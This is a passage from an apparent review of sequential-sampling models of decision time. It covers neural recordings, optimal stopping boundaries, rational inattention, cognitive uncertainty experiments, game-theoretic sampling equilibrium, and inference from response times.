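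The difference between the two regions is uncertain, because no patient had enough responsive sites in both for Goueytes and colleagues to test it statistically. The early link in the pre-supplementary motor area may arise only because they sorted the trials by a confidence that formed later, elsewhere in the brain. The result for changes of mind disappeared when they restricted the analysis to the 41 accumulating sites, perhaps because trials with a change of mind were rare. The recordings also did not distinguish evidence for left from evidence for right. Nobody stimulated or silenced either region, so the data do not establish the causal claim implied by "drives" in the paper's title.

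### Firing rates and beliefs

In some tasks, a firing rate could represent a degree of confidence. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) showed monkeys a sequence of symbols that varied in how reliably they indicated the right answer. Parietal neurons roughly added up the log-odds, and the monkeys' choices and response times were consistent with deciding once that sum reached a threshold. With only two possibilities and known reliabilities, the log-odds determine the probability that a choice is right, as in Wald's test. Confidence may also affect behavior through these neurons. *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* reports that LIP activity was at an intermediate level when monkeys took a sure bet that Kiani and Shadlen offered them.

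The precision of a belief is harder to find in brain recordings. If the diner does not know how much two lunches differ and has accumulated evidence of 2, the variance of her belief is 0.5 after one unit of time and 0.11 after eight. A neuron whose firing rate follows the evidence would fire equally fast in both cases, so we cannot tell from its rate alone how precise her belief is.

Firing rates in LIP depend on more than the evidence. Steinemann and colleagues found that average LIP activity rose even when no dots moved together, and attributed this to an urgency signal. *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* (2013) models the rate as the gap between the monkey's estimate and a threshold that changes with time, so the rate can rise while the estimate stays the same.

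Activity that tracks elapsed time is not enough to show that neurons represent variance. When the noise in the samples is fixed and known, the variance of the belief depends only on time, so any clock in the brain would track the belief's precision perfectly. To test whether neurons represent variance, an experimenter would need to make the samples more or less noisy while keeping the viewing time and average evidence the same. The activity would then have to change with the noise, and the monkey would have to act on it, for instance by taking the sure bet more often when the samples are noisier. The usual moving-dot experiments vary the strength of the motion, which also changes the average evidence, so they cannot separate a belief's precision from its content.

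## How long it pays to think: the cost of time and the difficulty of the problem

Silencing part of the colliculus raised a monkey's boundary, but this doesn't explain the boundary's original position. Economists usually explain it by saying that the decision-maker sets the boundary where further thought is no longer worth the time. If she doesn't know how much the options differ, this reasoning implies that the boundaries should narrow over time. If she knows how hard the problem is, the mathematics is much simpler and implies that she should decide quickly on very hard problems as well as easy ones.

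### Where to stop when time has a price

Suppose that one of two options is right, and that each is equally likely to be. The decider earns 1 if she picks the right option and 0 if she doesn't, and every unit of time costs her c. She knows the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, r = (m/s)², which is higher for easier problems.

At any moment her prospects depend only on her current belief, because the time she has already spent is gone whatever she does next. She should therefore stop at a fixed degree of certainty, as in Wald's test. If she stops when the log-odds reach L in favor of either option, the formulas for the fixed-boundary model become

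accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

mean decision time = (L/2r) × tanh(L/2)

She chooses L to make accuracy minus c times the mean decision time as large as possible. Raising L a little improves accuracy at the rate

1 / (4 cosh²(L/2))

and adds to the cost at the rate

(c/2r) × [tanh(L/2) + (L/2) / cosh²(L/2)]

At the best L these are equal. Multiplying both by 4r cosh²(L/2) and simplifying gives

r = (c/2) × (2L + e^L − e^−L)

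The right-hand side increases with L, so each r has exactly one solution. L depends on r and c only through their ratio r/c, so halving the cost of time makes her exactly as accurate as doubling r.

The table takes c = 1, so one unit of time costs as much as the reward is worth. The last column describes a decider who uses the third row's best evidence boundary for every problem.

| Squared signal-to-noise ratio r | Accuracy, best boundary | Mean decision time, best boundary | Mean decision time, same boundary for all |
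|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.012 | 0.176 |
| 2.2 | 73% | 0.106 | 0.158 |
| 5.6 | 88% | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 31 | 98% | 0.062 | 0.074 |

With the best boundary, accuracy rises as problems get easier, but decision time rises and then falls. It peaks when r is about 5c, where c is the cost of time. Even at that peak, where she is right 86 per cent of the time, her thinking costs on average only about 14 per cent of the reward.

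Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, proves that this inverse U is general in the two-possibility model. It holds even if being right matters more for one option than for the other, and replacing the cost per unit of time with discounting does not make the relationship run in a single direction. An easier problem makes each moment of thought more informative, so it is worth aiming for greater certainty, which lengthens the decision. But the evidence also builds up faster, which shortens it. The first effect is larger when the problem is nearly hopeless, and the second is larger when it is already fairly easy.

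An average time of 0.1 could therefore belong to a problem she gets right 71 per cent of the time or to one she gets right 96 per cent of the time. Among the harder problems, she is right more often on those that take longer, but among the easier ones she is right less often on those that take longer.

### Whether the decider can see the difficulty

The last column of the table has no inverse U. A decider who uses the same boundary for every problem spends the most time on the problems where thinking achieves least. This contrast is central to Gonçalves (2026), a revised version of the paper, in which response time rises steadily with difficulty unless the decider sees the difficulty beforehand and adjusts the boundary.

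If each second of thought reduces the diner's payoff by 0.16, her boundary of 8 is the best one for lunches that differ in value by 1. When the lunches differ by only 0.25, the same boundary gives her 73 per cent accuracy after 0.74 seconds. Her choice is then worth 0.18 on average, but the time she spends thinking reduces this by 0.12, to 0.06. Tossing a coin would have given her 0.125 on average. If she had known the difference was so small, she would have done best to think for about 0.05 seconds, roughly one sample, and be right 56 per cent of the time.

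Gonçalves assumes that people can see a problem's difficulty in advance to some extent, but concedes that they often learn how hard it is only by working on it. A glance is enough to tell a long tax form from a short one. It is less likely to show that two lunches are nearly equal, since finding that out is most of the decision. The inverse U should therefore appear mainly where people can see the difficulty in advance. Where they can't, the uncertain-difference model is the better guide, and hard choices should take longest.

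The same reasoning applies to ability. Gonçalves lets the decider choose how much effort to exert at each moment, and defines a more able person as one who finds the same effort less burdensome. The best level of effort is constant and proportional to ability, so doubling someone's ability has the same effect as doubling r. With c = 1 again, on a hard problem where r is 1 for the less able person, she thinks for 0.059 time units on average and is right 62 per cent of the time, while someone twice as able thinks for 0.101 and is right 72 per cent of the time. On an easy problem where r is 20 for the less able person, she thinks for 0.082, while the more able person thinks for 0.052 and is slightly more accurate. Gonçalves cites studies of mental tests that found this pattern, with more able people faster on simple items and slower on complex ones. Because greater ability can shorten or lengthen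 response times, it is risky to pool the times of different people.

### A small bonus as a measure of difficulty

If response time cannot rank problems by difficulty, researchers need another measure. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) mention two, the number of errors people make and the amount they must be paid to use one decision rule instead of another. Counting errors works only if the experimenter knows the right answer, which is rarely the case when people choose an insurance plan or a lunch.

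Gonçalves proposes paying people one extra cent for choosing a particular option and observing how much more often they choose it. In the model, the harder the problem, the more the bonus shifts choices. If the bonus is worth 1 per cent of the reward for being right, it raises the share of people choosing that option by about 10, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.02 percentage points for the four problems in the table. Someone who is 98 per cent sure when she stops has little reason to change her answer for a cent, while someone who is only 52 per cent sure has little to lose by changing it.

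Besides its steady direction, the measure has the advantage over response time that the experimenter need not know people's preferences, which may differ as long as their distribution is the same in both problems. But a small bonus moves choices very little unless the problem is nearly hopeless. Detecting a shift of 0.8 points would take tens of thousands of choices, so in practice the bonus would have to be larger. The stakes must also be equal in both problems. A cent shifts choices more when being right is worth ten cents than when it is worth ten dollars, so an unimportant problem could be mistaken for a difficult one. Gonçalves mentions work in progress with Nunnari and Zarate-Pina that supports the method, but leaves open whether it works when people cannot see the difficulty at once.

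### Paying for information all at once

Much of economics ignores the time that thinking takes. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a person gets information in a single step, and more informative signals have a higher cost. This cost is usually proportional to the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one possibility is certain.

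Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, show what price corresponds to sampling over time. Suppose the decider starts with even odds. If she stops with a probability q that one particular option is right, the price of reaching that belief is

(c/2r) × (2q − 1) × log(q/(1 − q))

and the price of a whole sampling plan is the average of this over the beliefs at which it may end. For a plan that always stops at log-odds of L or −L, this is just c times the mean decision time given above. The result is more general, however. Any two stopping rules that produce the same spread of final beliefs take the same time on average, however differently they get there. In the two-possibility model, a person can also reach any spread of beliefs that averages to her starting belief, though complete certainty takes forever.

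The next table compares the two prices. Each column sets the price of reaching 73 per cent certainty to 1.

| Certainty when she stops | Price of sampling over time | Entropy price |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 98% | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| 100% | infinite | 6.2 |

When entropy is used to measure the cost of information, the last steps toward certainty cost much less. Morris and Strack find that this requires the cost of each moment of sampling to be proportional to the variance of the current belief. A moment of thought at 88 per cent certainty would then cost 42 per cent as much as one at 50 per cent, and a moment at 98 per cent only 7 per cent as much. They think this could describe the burden of mental processing but find it less natural for gathering information physically, because the hundredth laboratory test costs as much as the first.

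When there are more than two possibilities, sampling over time also makes similar ones more costly to tell apart. In Morris and Strack's formula, the cost of distinguishing two possibilities is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their drift rates, so halving the difference quadruples the cost. The entropy cost does not depend on similarity. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, reports that Dean and Neligh tested this in 2023 with a perceptual task and found that people distinguished widely separated stimuli better than close ones, even when the rewards were the same. This is the direction that sampling predicts, and it counts against entropy as the cost of perceptual information.

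### Choosing which evidence to collect

In the models above, the decider chooses only when to stop sampling. In Hébert and Woodford's (2019) *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, she also chooses at each moment what kind of evidence to collect. Information is costly, and she prefers to gather it gradually instead of all at once. Her choice probabilities are then exactly those of a one-step rational inattention model with a suitable information cost. Her stopping boundaries follow from the rewards and the cost of delay, so the model can predict what happens when these change, which a fitted boundary in a drift-diffusion model cannot do on its own.

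Hébert and Woodford also find that choices alone are not enough to determine how a decision maker's belief moved. Depending on the conditions, it may drift and fluctuate continuously, as in the drift-diffusion model, or make large, sudden jumps. Both processes produce the same choice probabilities but can produce different distributions of decision times, so response times can help tell them apart.

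Woodford (2014), in *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice*, reverses the usual problem by keeping the boundaries of the drift-diffusion model fixed and asking what evidence the decision maker should accumulate. In the model, a mental sensor repeatedly sends one of two signals, "left" or "right", until it has sent one a set number of times more than the other. A perfect sensor would always send the correct signal, so nobody would make mistakes and all choices would take equally long. Woodford instead limits how much information, measured by entropy, the sensor can convey about the options. Under that limit, the best signals are random, and the drift depends on the evidence accumulated so far as well as on the values of the options.

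Woodford compared this model with the standard drift-diffusion model, each with three free parameters, on the snack choices that Krajbich and colleagues had collected. Woodford's model fitted the choices slightly better and the average response times for each level of difficulty slightly worse. But it predicted that people would be slower when they chose the lower-rated snack, by roughly the amount seen in the data, whereas the standard model predicts no difference. Both models predicted response times that varied more than the observed ones, perhaps because neither allows the boundary to narrow.

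Woodford's explanation of response times relies on the assumption that the mind developed in a world where opportunities sometimes disappear before a person has chosen, and that the sensor has adapted to this. If opportunities lasted forever, the best sensor would make easy and hard choices take equally long on average, but in the snack data they clearly do not.

### Do people spend their time well?

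Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, asked people to make 27 choices between rewards at different dates. If people allocate their time well, they should think longer when two rewards are closer in value. A model built on this idea explained 54 per cent of the variance in average decision time across the choices. But a decider with an arbitrary fixed boundary would also take longer over close choices, so the result is consistent with people allocating their time well, but is a weak test of it.

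Close choices also matter least. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) note that longer response times for gambles of nearly equal value appear to be at odds with their model, in which people do not spend valuable time on choices with little at stake. People may take longer because they don't know beforehand how little is at stake, as in the uncertain-difference model, but even then they should stop deliberating at some point.

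Oud and colleagues (2016) concluded that people give up too late. Their participants did not respond to incentives to save time for choices where the better option was worth much more, and spent too long on those where the difference was small. Imposing a deadline improved their earnings, but only slightly. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) disputes part of this conclusion. In its first experiment, some participants were faster than the best policy and others slower, so a deadline that helps the slow ones would hurt the fast ones. The paper also objects that earlier experiments mixed easy and hard trials without any cue, so participants might have applied one narrowing boundary to all of them. If it narrowed too slowly, they would have spent too long on any trial that ran long, hard or easy.

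Experimenters can remove much of this ambiguity by setting the price of each sample. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) designed an experiment in which they could calculate the best sampling strategy, and found that people bought too much information when it was relatively expensive. The extra information reduced their mistakes, but not by enough to cover its cost. With practice some moved closer to the best strategy, but they had not reached it by the end of the experiment.

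Other experiments measure the cost of time through the reward rate. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) cite perceptual studies in which people adjusted their decision times to increase it. In *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*, 31 people reported perceptual decisions by moving an arm, and 14 of them decided faster when the movement took longer. Their reward rate would have been about 5 per cent lower if they had not sped up. In the reward-rate formula of Tajima and colleagues, however, a longer delay between decisions lowers the value of each second, so a person already deciding at the best speed should slow down. The benefit of speeding up therefore suggests that these 14 people had been taking too long before.

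The cost of time can also vary. In Bhui's doctoral thesis, people who worked at a task for longer than they had expected became much more eager to finish. They sped up, did worse work and gave up earnings. An experimenter who assumed a constant cost would conclude that they used their time poorly, but their behavior could be sensible if they disliked overrunning.

Professionals might time their decisions better than laboratory volunteers do. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) uses chess games, in which a computer can judge the quality of each move. Players with more time left on the clock took longer over their moves, and they also chose better moves when thinking time was equal. Theory predicts both results when the cost of time falls and the boundary widens. Slower moves were still worse on average, as in most data that mix easy and hard problems. The paper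 compares situations that players reached through their own earlier decisions, so the results fit the theory but do not show that players use their time as well as they could.

### Deciding how long to decide

All of these models assume that choosing a boundary takes no time or effort. But to find the best L, the diner would have to know r and c and solve an equation, which is much harder than choosing lunch. If thinking takes time, so does thinking about how long to think, and so does deciding how much thought to give to that. Someone who tried to optimize at every level would never reach a decision. This *regress objection* is a serious problem for any theory in which the person works out the stopping rule on the spot.

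Woodford avoids this problem by supposing that nobody does the calculation. In his model, a fast automatic process has adapted to the choices the person has usually faced, and she applies it without recalculating. The process may keep its old settings even when an experimenter tells her what choices to expect. The boundary is easy to use, since she only has to notice when the evidence reaches it. People could learn where to set it by trial and error, as the gradual improvement in the experiment by Descamps and colleagues suggests.

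Setting the boundary precisely is also worth very little. In the problem with r = 5.6 and c = 1, she should stop at 88 per cent certainty, which earns her 0.745 after the deduction for her time. If she stops at 82 or 92 per cent instead, she loses only about 0.01. Correcting such an error is therefore worth at most about 0.01 units of time, less than a tenth of what she uses on the problem itself. Deliberating about that correction would be worth even less, so she loses almost nothing by stopping the regress after one rough guess.

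This reply is weaker when she is badly wrong about the difficulty. If she uses the boundary for r = 5.6 on a problem with r = 0.2, she gets 0.42, less than the 0.5 she would get by guessing at once. Past experience helps only if the new problem resembles the old ones. The reply also lets a theorist excuse almost any misuse of time as the best policy for some environment that the person used to live in. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to train people in a known environment, change the difficulty or the cost of time, and measure how quickly their boundaries adjust.

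## Imprecise reasoning in economic decisions and games

Suppose the restaurant now asks the diner how much she would pay for a new set menu, instead of which of two lunches she wants. Her tastes and budget determine the best answer, but she has to work it out. Economists call the random error she makes in doing so *cognitive noise*, and it would remain even if she knew every fact about the food.

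### The pull toward a default

An answer comes to mind before she thinks, perhaps $10, because lunch usually costs about that. This is her *default*. Suppose her initial belief about the best answer is Gaussian, centered on the default, with a variance of 1. Each thought then gives her a sample, which equals the best answer plus noise with a variance of 4. The average of her samples is her internal estimate, and she does best to combine it with the default, weighting each by its precision:

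answer = w × estimate + (1 − w) × default

The default's weight is its share of the total precision, which equals the posterior variance divided by the prior variance, so

w = 1 − posterior variance / prior variance

The weight on the estimate is therefore the share of her initial uncertainty that thinking has removed. The table shows her average answer if the best answer is $12.

| Samples | Posterior variance | Weight on the estimate | Average answer | Chance that the best answer is more than 50 cents away |
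|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $10.00 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $11.00 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 | $11.50 | 32% |
| 36 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $11.80 | 11% |

A hurried answer stays near the default. If another diner's best answer is $8, she will say $9 on average after four samples. The two diners' average answers are then only $2 apart, although they should pay amounts $4 apart. Neither is being careless, because weighting the internal estimate with the default halves the mean squared error after four samples, from 1 to 0.5.

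Michael Woodford's 2020 review, *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation, and Choice*, traces this approach to psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive. Someone judging a length from a noisy impression does best to shift the estimate toward the average length, and Woodford argues that economists can treat payoffs and probabilities in much the same way. Woodford and two colleagues placed the noise in people's perception of a lottery's probabilities, whereas Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, place it in people's perception of the best decision because they doubt that it has a single source.

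### Asking people how unsure they are

Enke and Graeber define *cognitive uncertainty* as the probability a person assigns to the best decision being more than a set distance from the one she made. The last column of the table is an example. Because the question is about a quantity, her answer should depend on the precision of her belief rather than her confidence that one option is better than another.

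More than 3,000 people took part in online experiments that measured how certain they were of their own answers. In the main lottery experiment, 500 people considered lotteries with a 1 to 99 per cent chance of winning $15 to $25, and stated the certain amount that was worth as much to them. On the next screen they said how certain they were, in steps of 5 per cent, that they really valued the lottery within 50 cents of that amount. Another 500 people saw one, three or five balls drawn from one of two bags and stated the probability that the computer had picked a particular bag. They then said how certain they were that the statistically optimal guess lay within one percentage point of theirs. Both groups also estimated the chance that an investment in American shares would be worth less than a given amount after a year.

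People reported some uncertainty about 83 per cent of the lottery valuations, 93 per cent of the guesses about bags and 97 per cent of the forecasts. When the same problem came up twice, the two reports of uncertainty correlated at about 0.7. When people felt less certain, their answers also differed more between the two occasions, though these correlations were only 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for bags.

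People who were more uncertain responded less to the probabilities. Each extra percentage point in the chance of winning raised valuations by 0.73 per cent of the prize when people reported no uncertainty, but by only about 0.40 per cent when they reported 50 per cent uncertainty. The next table shows the fitted valuations for a $20 prize.

| Chance of winning $20 | Average winnings | Valuation, no reported uncertainty | Valuation, 50% uncertainty |
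|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.20 |
| 50% | $10 | $11.20 | $10.40 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.10 | $13.60 |

Uncertain people pay more for long shots and less for near certainties. Economists have known of this pattern since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and have usually attributed it to *probability weighting*, a fixed tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Enke and Graeber attribute much of it to noise. They estimate a default answer of 43 per cent of the prize in the lottery task and a probability of 52 per cent in the bag task. In the bag task, the slope fell from 0.71 when people reported no uncertainty to about 0.50 when they reported 50 per cent uncertainty.

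The averages in the table are too high for long shots even when people reported no uncertainty, although the median answer in that group was close to the average winnings. Either some people's answers are noisier than they realize, or part of the flattening has another cause.

Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder without changing the right answer. Some participants saw a 10 per cent chance written as (7×6/2 − 11) per cent. This raised reported uncertainty by 45 per cent for lotteries and 48 per cent for bags, and made answers flatter. In earlier experiments with 1,400 other people, replacing a known probability with one drawn from a narrow range raised uncertainty by 23 and 33 per cent and had a similar effect on answers. If people weighted probabilities in a fixed way, writing the probabilities as sums would not have changed their answers.

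*Complexity and Time* (2023), by Enke, Graeber and Ryan Oprea, extended the method to choices between money now and money later. Noise should make people respond too little to the length of a delay, so that they look very impatient over short delays and oddly patient over long ones. In the study, people who reported more cognitive uncertainty showed more of the familiar anomalies in such choices. The anomalies also appeared when people valued payments that shrank in steps but arrived immediately, where impatience could not have caused them.

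### Choosing how precisely to reason

Enke and Graeber take the precision of a person's estimate as given. The estimate is less precise for harder problems, but the person does not choose how long to think. They mention that sequential sampling could produce the estimate but do not develop the idea.

*Introspection* (Limpert, 2025), a working paper about political attitudes, adds the choice of how long to deliberate. It starts from the fact that people often give different answers to the same survey question a few days apart. In the model, a respondent asked for her preferred tax rate recalls conversations and articles, each a noisy sample of what she really prefers. Her payoff falls with the time she spends recalling and with the square of the error in her answer.

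One more sample lowers the variance of her belief by roughly the square of that variance divided by the noise variance of a sample. She should stop when this reduction is worth no more than the sample costs, so

posterior variance when she stops = √(noise variance × cost per sample)

If her variance is already below this level, she gives her default at once. Unlike in a choice between two lunches, what she recalls doesn't affect when she stops, because only the variance matters here. The prior variance is 1 throughout the table.

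| Noise variance of a sample | Cost per sample | Samples taken | Posterior variance | Typical gap between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 28 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1/64 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 1/64 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The people in the second and last rows think for equally long, but one removes three-quarters of her initial uncertainty and the other only a quarter. People think longer when thinking takes them little effort, and they then end up more certain. They may also think longer when the question is harder, but they then end up less certain. When the question is very hard, they give up early.

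The last column assumes that the respondent has forgotten her first answer and draws fresh samples the second time. Under Limpert's stopping rule, as thinking takes less effort, the gap between her answers grows until the estimate has half of the weight and then shrinks. In the first three rows it goes from 0 to 0.61 and then down to 0.47. Limpert concludes that answers become less stable as thinking takes less effort, since someone who never thinks always repeats her default, but this holds only until the estimate has half of the weight. The paper's formula for instability does not follow from its stopping rule. A tired respondent may therefore be more or less consistent than a fresh one, depending on how much both think.

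The stopping rule also implies that a quicker answer can rest on a more precise belief. With the costs and noise in the second row, a respondent who starts with a variance of 4 takes 15 samples and stops at a variance of 0.25, while one who starts at 0.2 answers immediately with a more precise belief.

Ilut and Valchev (2023), in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, explain where such a good starting point might come from. In their model, a person remembers her past conclusions and the circumstances in which she reached them. Her default is an estimate based on those memories, with more weight on situations like the present one. She can also think afresh and choose how precisely to do so, but gaining more information takes more effort. She thinks afresh only if her default is uncertain enough, so she deliberates in unfamiliar situations and follows habit in familiar ones.

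A person can then go on making the same mistake without noticing. Suppose a household wrongly believes that it can afford to spend freely. Its savings fall until it reaches its borrowing limit, and they stay there. Every month then looks familiar, so the household feels sure of what to do and never thinks the decision through again. Ilut and Valchev call this a *learning trap* and use it to explain why many households go for years with almost no savings. The household decides quickly and confidently, and its past thinking has made its belief precise, but the belief may be some way from the truth.

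### Does longer thought reduce cognitive uncertainty?

At a fixed level of difficulty, more samples should leave people less uncertain and make their answers respond more to the facts. The evidence for this is thin. In Enke and Graeber's data, people who took twice as long over the whole study had cognitive uncertainty about 1 percentage point lower for lotteries, 1 point higher for bags and 2 points higher for share prices. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

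Thinking may still help. The total time includes instructions, a reasoning test and a questionnaire, and the comparison is between different people. In Limpert's model, some of them would be slow because thinking takes them little effort and others because they find the questions hard, and the two effects on uncertainty could cancel out. Lee and Daunizeau found that people became more certain after choosing between foods, but that could be because they rated the foods twice.

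Enke and Graeber cite earlier work in which cognitive noise depended on time pressure. A direct test of the sampling account would randomly assign people five or twenty seconds to value the same lotteries, then ask how certain they were. If the account is right, the extra time should lower their uncertainty and steepen their responses by related amounts, since the same posterior variance determines both. If responses steepened but reported uncertainty did not change, people would probably be reporting something other than the precision of their beliefs.

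### What else reported uncertainty might reflect

Carelessness could produce the link between reported uncertainty and flat answers without any cognitive noise, because someone who clicks at random will report uncertainty she doesn't feel and give answers that ignore the probabilities. Enke and Graeber reply that among people who report at least some uncertainty, answers still get flatter as reported uncertainty rises. That rules out purely random clicking, but the link could still come from people who generally pay less attention and know it. Enke and Graeber also excluded more than half of the potential participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely but leaves a rather select group.

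Reports of uncertainty may also depend on how people like to describe themselves. Women reported 5 to 11 percentage points more uncertainty than men, as they often do when researchers ask about confidence. Controlling for gender, age, education and test scores hardly changed the main estimates. Participants had no financial incentive to report accurately, so the best evidence that the reports are meaningful is their modest correlation with changes between repeated answers.

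The question also doesn't distinguish between several kinds of ignorance. A person may not know how much she dislikes risk, may not know the rule for combining probabilities, or may know the rule but make a mistake in the arithmetic. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that their measure therefore cannot test theories about the source of the noise. They also leave open whether noise flattens answers directly or whether people give cautious answers because they know they may be wrong. The experiments with sums are stronger evidence than the correlations because the experimenters changed the difficulty. But the experiments both raised uncertainty and flattened answers, so they can't settle which of these accounts is right.

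People who follow a shortcut may make errors quickly and without feeling uncertain. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, argue that people mix noisy calculation with simple shortcuts, such as taking a sure payment whenever there is one. In two experiments, one on updating beliefs and one on lotteries, they found that errors were faster than correct answers when the shortcut pointed to the wrong option, and slower when it pointed to the right one. Noise with no bias toward either option would not produce this pattern.

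However, a single accumulation process could also make choices of the sure payment quick, whether right or wrong, if its starting point lay closer to the boundary for that option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also report that in the lottery experiment the error rate jumps at the point where the sure payment stops being the better option. A biased starting point would produce that jump too, because people would still choose the sure payment more than half of the time when the options are equally good. The results are good evidence that noise alone cannot explain the errors, but weaker evidence for a separate mental process.

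### Sampling an opponent's behavior

In a game, a player's best action depends on what other people do. Gonçalves (2020), in *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium*, supposes that each player is unsure how often her opponents choose each action and can observe examples of their behavior one at a time, at a cost. She may do this by remembering similar situations or looking through records. She stops when another observation is not worth its cost and chooses the best action given her belief.

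Each player samples her opponents' choices before making her own, and her opponents do the same. In a *sequential sampling equilibrium*, the frequencies each player samples from are those that result from everyone's sampling. The process can be pictured as a long line of newcomers who each look up a few past games, play once and leave. Gonçalves shows that an equilibrium corresponds to a pattern of play at which such a process can settle.

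In a game between a Matcher and a Clasher, each player chooses *a* or *b*. The Matcher wins 1 if the choices agree, and the Clasher wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the Matcher's prize rises to 1.5 when both choose *a*. In a *Nash equilibrium*, where each player responds perfectly to the other's true frequencies, the Matcher still chooses *a* half of the time, because the Clasher's prizes have not changed and only an even split leaves the Clasher indifferent. The Clasher now chooses *a* only 40 per cent of the time. In experiments, however, people choose an action more often when their own prize for it rises.

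Suppose both players start out thinking that every frequency is equally likely, and that an observation costs 0.05. The Clasher does best to look once and choose the opposite of what she sees. The Matcher chooses a if his first observation is a. If it is b, he looks again, and chooses b only if he sees b both times. Let p be the probability that the Matcher chooses a. The Clasher then chooses b with probability p, so the Matcher sees b twice, and chooses b, with probability p². In equilibrium 1 − p = p², so p is about 62 per cent. With equal prizes both players would look once and p would be 50 per cent, so the higher prize makes the Matcher choose a more often, as in the experiments.

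The next table follows the Matcher. He should choose a if the Clasher chooses a more than 40 per cent of the time.

| What he observes | His choice | How often this happens | His estimate of the Clasher's share of a | Variance of his belief | His confidence in his choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 38% | 67% | 0.056 | 84% |
| b, then a | a | 24% | 50% | 0.050 | 65% |
| b, then b | b | 38% | 25% | 0.038 | 78% |

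The slower Matchers have more precise beliefs, are less sure of their choices, and give estimates closer to 40 per cent, the point of indifference. Gonçalves proves this more generally for two-action games with a standard family of prior beliefs. The boundaries narrow toward the point of indifference, as in the uncertain-difference model, and meet there after a finite number of observations. Beliefs differ between players because each has seen different examples, and they lean toward the prior. The Matchers' average estimate is 47 per cent, although the true share is 38.

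The theory also predicts that when the Matcher's prize for a goes up, the Clasher will choose b more often and faster, and a less often and more slowly. Gonçalves found both patterns in data that Evan Friedman and Jeremy Ward had collected on six games of this kind. In 3,300 decisions, players who took twice as long reported beliefs about 2 percentage points closer to the point of indifference. The effect is small, and Gonçalves presents it as suggestive evidence rather than a test against other theories.

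As players give up less payoff for each observation, they take more observations, their beliefs settle around the true frequencies and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In the example, the Matcher's share of a would return to 50 per cent and the Clasher's would approach 40. Nash equilibria in which a player uses an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse cannot arise this way. Convergence also requires players to look far enough ahead. A player who considers only whether the next observation could change her mind may never start sampling, and then she will not reach a Nash equilibrium however little she would give up for each observation.

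Raising all the prizes has the same effect as making deliberation less burdensome. When the stakes are high enough, players choose only actions that survive several rounds of reasoning, each of which discards actions that make sense only if the opponent does something already ruled out. Gonçalves cites experiments in which higher stakes led people to think longer and choose more sophisticated actions.

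The theory depends heavily on the assumption that thinking about opponents is informative. Friedman and Ward's participants received no feedback between games, so they could not have been sampling real plays of the games they faced. They may have drawn on examples from similar situations, but those examples may not match how their opponents behaved. An experiment in which players buy records of past play, one at a time, would test the theory more directly.

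*The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (Golman, Bhatia and Kane, 2019) describes a player who repeatedly imagines one of her opponent's moves, which strengthens her preference for her own actions that do well against it. She then imagines one of her own moves, which changes what she expects the opponent to do. After a limited number of steps, she takes the action she prefers most. On a standard set of games, the model predicted individuals' choices better than four established theories when each was tested on games left out of the fitting. The process uses no information about what the opponent actually does, so a player who thinks for longer need not end up with a more accurate belief.

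## What can be inferred from how long someone took

The models so far start with a person's preferences, noise and boundary, and predict what she chooses and how long she takes. A shopkeeper, an employer or an economist sees only the choice and the time, and has to infer the preferences, noise and boundary from them. White and Kitchen (2022) call this the *reverse-inference problem*. A long response time may come from a small difference between the options, a high boundary, poor samples or slow hand movement, and the observer has only one number to tell them apart.

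### Strength of preference from times alone

Two people both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, one after 5 seconds and the other after 10. The quicker person was probably further from indifference, and so is probably more patient. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) use a similar example in *Revealed strength of preference* to argue that response times can rank people who all make the same choice.

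An observer who never sees the choices can still learn from response times. One response time suggests how far a person is from indifference but not in which direction, because the basic drift-diffusion model predicts the same times for a drift rate of m as for −m. A second question can reveal the direction. If the later payment rises to $50, a patient person finds the choice easier and answers faster, while an impatient person answers more slowly.

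In one experiment, 61 people all began by deciding whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who minds losses 1.6 times as much as she enjoys gains is indifferent, because 1.6 × 7.50 is 12. Forty-four people declined, and from that choice alone an observer learns only that they weigh losses more than 1.6 times as heavily as gains. But those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses, as measured over all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was similar (0.41), but with so few people it could be chance.

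Konovalov and Krajbich ignored the choices in three further sets of data, in which 39 people chose between gambles and sure amounts, 41 chose between earlier and later payments, and 30 divided money between themselves and a stranger. For each question they calculated how patient, loss-averse or fair-minded a person would have to be to find the two options equally good. They then averaged these values over the slowest tenth of each person's answers.

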